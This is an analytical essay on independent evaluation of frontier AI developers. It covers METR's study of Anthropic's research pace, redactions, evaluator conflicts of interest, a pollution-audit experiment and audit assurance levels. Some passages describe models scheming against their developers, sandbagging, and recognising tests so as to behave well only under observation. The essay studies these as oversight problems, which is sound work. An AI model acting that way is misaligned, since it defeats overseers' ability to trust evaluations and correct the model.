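METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and held about 15 interviews. They also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, data on computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

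This access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. It therefore depended on Anthropic's scores for those models. If Anthropic had become better at eliciting its models' abilities over the period, some of the apparent acceleration would be due to better testing. METR did its own analysis of the data, but the study was closer to a very well-informed peer review than to independent validation. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

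METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR included unreleased models and could date each one by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which outsiders don't know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more plausible. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

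A ratio of two rates can be very sensitive to scores near the date that divides the two periods. Suppose, as an invented example, that an index rose from 100 to 120 in the two years before October 2025 and reached 139 a year later. The rates are 10 and 19 points a year, so the ratio is 1.9. If weak elicitation had made the October 2025 score three points too low, the true rates would be 11.5 and 16, and the ratio would be about 1.4. METR fitted its trend to many models, so one bad score matters less in its analysis.

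METR's confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so they distinguish less well between its newest models.

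Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't reconstruct it from the index. It is uncertain how far the estimate applies to open-ended work, since a benchmark can measure whether a model completes an experiment but not whether the experiment was worth doing.

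### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers close to the work disagreed about the cause. One told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

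In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals is nevertheless compatible with a twofold gain for the company, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows with a rough calculation. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments are equally important:

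algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If compute grows as before, labour has to become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her result is close to the poll's, but it depends heavily on her assumptions, and the agreement could be a coincidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. He uses a similar equation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means the computing power for testing ideas. Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much effective labour (2^(1/0.55)), but if compute doubles as well, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy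 more compute for them, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't address his concern, which is about compute for experiments. But the disagreement is partly about definitions. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably count the result as an effect of AI. Finding out how much it bought, and why, would require records that the company keeps private.

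### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. The threshold is an early warning, so a company could cross it while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

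In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

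METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its study of research pace. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

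Suppose the central estimate is 1.97 and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, an assumed figure that is narrower than METR's own range. The chance that the true factor is above two is then 46%. If we lower the centre to 1.8 because Anthropic suspected its estimate was high, the chance is still about 25%. The public report gave readers little reason to think the chance was nearly that large.

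Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, so checking it for errors would not have revealed a problem. It was misleading because the company left out the uncertainty when a small difference decided which side of the threshold the result fell on. A sceptic who applied the theory of voluntary disclosure and read "below" as "just below" would have been right. Most readers don't read company documents that way, and one who did could not have distinguished this case from one with a comfortable margin.

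A reviewer outside Anthropic with access to the private document could have noticed the difference between the two versions, and METR had already received unredacted drafts for earlier reviews. The longer study helped METR judge what the difference meant, because METR had separate evidence about the pace of research and could question the people who had produced the figures.

By early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. There is good reason to be less sure than she is, because METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, as METR thinks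 possible, the factor under the policy is smaller than METR's.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic could redact non-public information from both METR reports, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. In the study of research pace, METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed the redactions in a table, although some were hard to describe without revealing information it had agreed to leave out.

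Anthropic said it kept some details confidential because they could help other AI developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

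This is a serious problem because so much of the evidence needed judgement. METR wrote that many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them. Readers could have trusted a competent evaluator to report a single clear measurement correctly, but a second group of experts might reach a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the study's most important finding for anyone planning ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

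Cotra had argued against this kind of secrecy six weeks earlier. She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions, rather than also having to trust the evaluators' judgement. She sees three benefits in publishing the evidence. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees from faster progress. The public could also tell which evaluators were rigorous, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

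She doesn't expect full openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which she thinks came fairly close, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. She believes a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

Cotra's first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because a competitor that learns how Anthropic makes its models safer may also learn how it makes them faster. The conflict is sharper in a study of research pace than in an investigation of a security incident. Cotra wants rivals to copy monitoring and alignment methods, but someone who shares her worry about the speed of AI development would not want them to copy whatever doubled that speed. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. Anthropic could redact any non-public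 information, a much broader right than its stated reason required.

Some compromises would let more people check METR's reasoning without giving the evidence to competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and a few other areas, but only for a limited time. Anthropic could then keep an algorithmic technique secret while it was useful to rivals and release the evidence later. The signatories also want companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. If a second group read the same redacted material and independently estimated a factor of about two, the public would depend less on METR's judgement, although it still couldn't examine the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Cotra wants outside scientists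 to get the evidence promptly, and none of these proposals would achieve that.

### GovAI's seven questions

Companies and evaluators could avoid some of these disputes by settling the terms before an assessment begins. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for them to answer, with options and recommendations for each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
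| How do they gather evidence? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after agreed events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes; scheduled reviews only until continuous access is feasible |
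| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow redaction right |
| Who deals with serious findings? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually government if these fail |

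Omissions are easier to notice when evaluators use several kinds of evidence. A document may describe how staff should respond to an alert, an interview may reveal that they usually don't have time to do so, and the logs can show what happened. METR's study of research pace relied on documents, data and interviews, but not on direct experiments with the unreleased models.

The argument for keeping evaluators at the company continuously is that AI developers change their models, tools and permissions so often that a fixed review soon becomes out of date. A deadline may also discourage evaluators from following up on surprising results. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps staff at the largest banks. If a developer chooses when each review happens, it may invite evaluators mainly when it expects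 good results. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but they are hard to organise because evaluators need vetting, equipment and supervision.

Developers have reasonable objections to hosting evaluators. Evaluators in the office may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, and qualified people are scarce. Inviting them in could also create documents that later help someone sue the company, a risk it avoids by refusing. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, for example, a US court ordered it to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards such as company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and agreed procedures for legal demands. These would reduce the drawbacks of taking part, but refusing would still have an advantage as long as assessments are voluntary.

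By these standards, METR's study allowed unusually wide redaction. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings, and would require evaluators to state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. METR did state this, so readers know how much of the evidence is missing.

### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research has a narrower design. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. It concentrates on scheming, which means a model covertly working against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue developing frontier AI safely:

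- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while working inside the company.
- Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim requires different records. For the first, an evaluator could examine training environments; for the second, run tests; for the third, search logs of internal use; and for the fourth, check whether the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. The pilot at OpenAI covers all four claims in two stages, and Apollo will publish two reports.

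One clear attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use, but confirming the claim would be very hard. If an evaluator read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of attempts would be about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the company's models had produced ten million transcripts, as many as 10,000 attempts would still be compatible with that result, even if the evaluator could recognise every one. A search aimed at suspicious transcripts would do better, provided it didn't miss the same things as the company's own monitoring. A clean result on internal use therefore doesn't mean much unless the claim about detection holds.

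Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. When Apollo relies on OpenAI's attestation, the interview becomes a form of self-attestation. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would learn more from this than from an omission in a system card, because they would know that OpenAI had been asked and had not answered.

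Cotra doubts that assessments should be built around verifying companies' claims while those claims are so vague. She wants evaluators to investigate the important questions openly, as scientists would, and produce new evidence. Apollo's list partly addresses her concern because it specifies claims precise enough to test, but it covers only scheming. METR's reports of 5 November combine the two approaches. In the review, METR examined a claim Anthropic had made, and in the longer study it investigated how fast Anthropic's research was moving. An evaluator who tested only the claim might have approved it, because 1.97 is less than 2.

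## Who pays and chooses the reviewer

METR's staff could question Anthropic's figures on its research pace because Anthropic had given them access, which it could refuse next time. A reviewer in that position may be skilled and honest but still has a reason to keep the developer happy. Fees, hopes of further work and friendships with the developer's staff can give a reviewer the same reason.

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of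 roughly $70 billion. The money could matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work. A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, but it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes its operational dependence harder to judge.

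Future fees can matter more than the current one. If a developer renews an evaluator's yearly contract 90% of the time, the evaluator can expect 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 further contracts on average. If a reputation for harshness lowered the renewal rate to 60%, the average would fall to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. These rates are invented, but there is evidence of such pressure among credit rating agencies. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

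A developer can also bias the outcome by choosing the reviewer, without pressuring anyone. Three evaluators might give honest but different opinions of the same evidence, and a developer that knows their past work can hire the most lenient one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when someone other than the audited factory chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, take air and water samples, and report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off firms for inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years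 in a row.

In practice, factories could shop for a favourable report. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors presumably didn't take all the samples. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

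With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose factories at random for a new system, which covered 233 of them, while the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
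- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also repeated readings at some of the other factories, without telling the auditors in advance or using the results to set their pay. At those factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, presumably because those attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. The new system cut the false-compliance rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

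Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement came at least partly from the changed incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, with the reductions mostly at the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

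The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment didn't measure how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that accuracy pay improved reporting in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, auditors paid a higher fee could still take bribes if no one repeated their readings, and repeat readings are less effective if factories can still reward an auditor known for leniency.

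### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms making the same standard measurements, while AI evaluators are few and specialised. A lottery could assign a report on biological weapons to cybersecurity specialists. A third party could instead choose among the qualified groups that have no conflicts of interest, which would still take the decision away from the developer. But if only three groups were qualified and two had ties to the developer, only one would be left to choose.

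Repeat measurements are better for checking test scores than judgements about risk. Someone can rerun a benchmark, but no measurement can establish whether a model's risk is "low". A bonus for accurate risk judgements would therefore have to reward agreement with a second evaluator, who might make the same mistake.

Random checks also work best when an auditor produces many results. If someone rechecks each reading with 20% probability, the chance of rechecking at least one of ten false readings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. For an evaluator that publishes three false assessments in a year, the chance is only 1 − 0.8³, about 49%. A scheme for AI would need to recheck nearly every assessment or sample many findings within each one.

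The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Factories had reason to expect penalties if an honest auditor reported high emissions. An AI developer that receives a bad voluntary review may be embarrassed, but usually no regulator will act on the finding. The experiment is therefore evidence that changing who chooses and pays the reviewer can make reports more truthful, but weaker evidence that it would make AI safer.

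### Can METR check Anthropic?

METR takes no fees from developers, but Anthropic decides whether to give it access. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and wrote that the idea had a precedent in banking. The blogger Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

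Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet an accountant's standard of independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

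The next objection is that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom worked on evaluations, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this.

Gyges also raises concerns about METR's funding. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts valuable free access to their models. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

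METR undertakes to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments. According to its *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. An earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was then open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

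METR also has enough other money to survive losing a developer's goodwill. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million in funding through a philanthropic initiative, and its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Free model access is still a weakness. An evaluator needs access to test a model, but elizabethbarnes wrote that several companies also gave METR continuing access for its other research. A displeased company could withdraw that access without cancelling an evaluation.

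The strongest evidence in METR's favour is that friendship and fear of exclusion haven't stopped it from publishing embarrassing findings. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and METR later objected that Anthropic's "less than two" had hidden how close the company was to a threshold. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after three weeks of testing.

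Those findings also partly answer the objection about size, because they show that a few skilled people can find faults a large company has missed. But a few people can't cover everything the company does. Placing a team the size of METR's six-person group at Anthropic with each of five developers would take 30 people, nearly METR's entire staff as of September.

In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, from October 2025 to November 2026, METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion about the level of risk it examined. METR may have been right every time, but readers have not yet seen it reject such a conclusion. Friendships and the fear of losing access would matter most when a rejection was warranted. A reviewer under pressure could criticise a developer's methods freely and still avoid the one finding that might delay a model.

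Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's banking comparison a malicious lie. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei says that embedding has a precedent in banking, not that METR would have a bank supervisor's powers. METR had also disclaimed any such role, writing in an earlier statement, excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. But Gyges is right about the most important difference, which is that a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas METR has no right to stay at Anthropic, however candid it is about its role.

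### Evaluators' conditions and accountants' rules

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set minimum terms for such arrangements. Its general standard for third-party evaluations, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency. Its September 2026 open letter adds terms for embedded evaluators, including that they have contact with the board and come from more than one evaluation organisation. These terms would make it harder for a developer to hide evidence or rely on one friendly reviewer, but they bind only developers that agree to them.

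The US rules for auditors of public companies are more detailed about the auditor's own interests, and they have the force of law.

| Question | Auditors of US public companies | Evaluators of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the reviewer? | A committee of independent directors | Usually the developer; a government institute can choose to test a public model |
| Who pays? | The company, but the fee can't depend on the findings | The developer, donors or a government |
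| May the reviewer own shares? | Not if they work on the audit | Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't |
| What about relatives? | A close relative in a senior accounting role at the client can disqualify the auditor | METR discloses conflicts that it can't remove |
| Can the reviewer take a job there? | Audit staff must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial role | No common rule |
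| Can the reviewer do other business with the company? | The law bans bookkeeping and many other services | Accenture is both an evaluator and a large customer |
| Who checks the reviewer? | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Nobody with comparable powers |

Gyges's comparison with accountants is broadly fair but oversimplifies the rules on personal ties. Those rules list certain family relationships and jobs, but not friendships. Auditors must also pass a general test, which they fail if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that they could be impartial. A METR employee with a close friend at Anthropic might pass or fail, depending on the friend's job and how close they were.

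Accountants have not solved the payment problem either, since the audited company still pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and its false accounts came to light the next year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other work that auditors could do for companies they audit, and created the PCAOB. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt that proposal.

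An accounting rule would partly address the objection about revocable access. A US public company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements, and the auditor can say publicly whether it accepts the company's account. AI developers could promise the same for evaluators with almost no added burden. They could still end an arrangement, but they would have to announce it.

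### What each remedy would cost

Paying evaluators from a common pool would weaken the link between a fee and a favourable report. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His organisation, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models. Finding the money shouldn't be the main difficulty. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year alongside Accenture, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. But somebody has to run the pool, and its largest contributors may try to influence whom it pays. A developer could still pick a lenient evaluator unless the pool or another outside body made the choice.

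An insurer could pay instead. It would lose money if it relied on a weak evaluation, but only up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays up to $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss, so it has little reason to pay for checks against damage beyond the limit. It could also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit AI cover. Developers would pay for this through premiums and probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

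Having a third body assign the reviewer directly addresses reviewer shopping. But developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and a poor match could waste months. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes no sensitive information was exposed. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to object to an evaluator with weak security. They could be allowed a limited number of objections, each with a written reason, so that they couldn't keep refusing evaluators until they got a friendly one.

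Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, because an evaluator hoping for a job may be as reluctant to offend as one who has just left. The drawback is serious in such a small field. METR competes with developers for staff because it needs people who understand how the newest models are trained, and a two-year wait would make that knowledge less current. A ban that covered only evaluations of the person's former employer would lose less expertise, because someone who had just left Anthropic could still evaluate OpenAI.

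Accreditation would help buyers who can't judge an evaluator's competence. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, practitioners say the field relies on reputation and personal networks, and that a large company looking for an evaluator calls one of a few recognised names. Accreditors could test an evaluator's skills and security before it started work, but their fees and paperwork could shut out small newcomers, and the methods they certify could soon go out of date. Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on accreditation alone. Its auditors were certified and faced limits on repeat work, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

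A regulator of auditors could recheck work, as the engineering colleges did there, and could also punish evaluators who cut corners. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, which might gain work from compulsory audits but would also come under the new body's control. The regulator would need legislation and steady funding, and would have to recruit from the same few experts it would supervise. To limit that problem, it could begin by rechecking a few findings from each major assessment, which would take far fewer specialists than repeating the full assessment.

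## Which level of assurance suits which claim

A regulator will have too few specialists to check every claim thoroughly, however it recruits them, so it needs a way to decide how much checking each claim deserves. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 can help, because they describe how thorough an audit of a frontier developer was and therefore how much confidence it justifies.

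### Four levels of audit

An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. An auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. At each higher level, auditors see more for themselves and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they still take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
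|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements, including those about training | Achievable; early pilots had taken place |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, given better protection for secrets and agreed methods |
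| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independently selected teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

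Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit can detect dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but not those that need sophisticated elicitation. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. They should catch carelessness, but could still miss a secret training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 draws on arms-control treaty verification and is meant to work even against a rich and determined cheat. It could be used, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

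The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. For example, the public model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier one with broader permissions. A developer may also give the audited model a new tool the week after the audit, or protect its public service while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. An AAL-1 audit concentrates on one system, so it can rule out few of these errors.

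Self-attestation has no level because the scale grades audits, which Brundage and colleagues define as requiring a third party with access to non-public information. The levels measure how far that party's conclusion depends on the company's word. Self-attestation involves no third party, so readers depend on the company's word for everything. Anthropic's months of testing on its own models may well be better than an outsider's three weeks with an API, but readers have less reason to rely on it. Tests by outsiders with only public access have no level either, although one such test, Epoch AI's run of the released o3, corrected a very misleading impression.

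Assessments don't always fit one level. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and drew on interviews and internal records, which is typical of AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor should also rerun the developer's tests, and METR couldn't rerun Anthropic's tests of unreleased models because it couldn't run those models. Readers therefore need both the level and a list of what the auditors saw.

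### What a favourable report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a favourable report. All the inputs below are illustrative, and they aren't estimates of how well audits at the four levels perform. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe before anyone checks it, and that a safe model gets a favourable report 95% of the time. If an unsafe model gets one with probability m, the chance that a model with a favourable report is unsafe is

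0.10 × m / (0.10 × m + 0.90 × 0.95).

The remaining risk is about 6.6% if a check passes 60% of unsafe models, about 3.4% if it passes 30% and about 1.2% if it passes 10%. If a developer would publish a favourable report 95% of the time whether or not its model was safe, m would be 0.95 and the risk would stay at 10%, so readers would learn nothing from the report even if the model was safe.

The 1.2% figure holds only if the strict check has some chance of catching every kind of unsafe model. Suppose a quarter of unsafe models would pass any test, perhaps because they recognise tests and behave well in them. The strict check still passes 10% of the others, so overall it passes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 32.5% of unsafe models. The remaining risk is then about 3.7%, slightly higher than after a check that passes 30% of unsafe models but has no such blind spot.

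A second favourable report from an equally strict and independent evaluator lowers the risk only from 3.7% to 3.1%, because both evaluators miss the same quarter. Without this blind spot, the risk would fall from 1.2% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that the second evaluator examines logs of real use instead, and that this check passes half of all unsafe models, including half of those in the blind spot. If it also passes 95% of safe models, two favourable reports leave a risk of about 2.0%. In this example, adding a weak check of a different kind reduces the risk more than adding a second strong check of the same kind. Anyone paying for two assessments should therefore find out what each could miss before choosing the two most impressive evaluators.

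An unfavourable report is informative even from the lenient check. In the first example, it would raise the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 47%, because the lenient check rarely rejects a safe model. An unfavourable report from the strict check would raise the chance to about 67%. About a third of the models that the strict check rejects would therefore be safe, and their developers would have some reason to complain about the delay.

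### When each kind of check is enough

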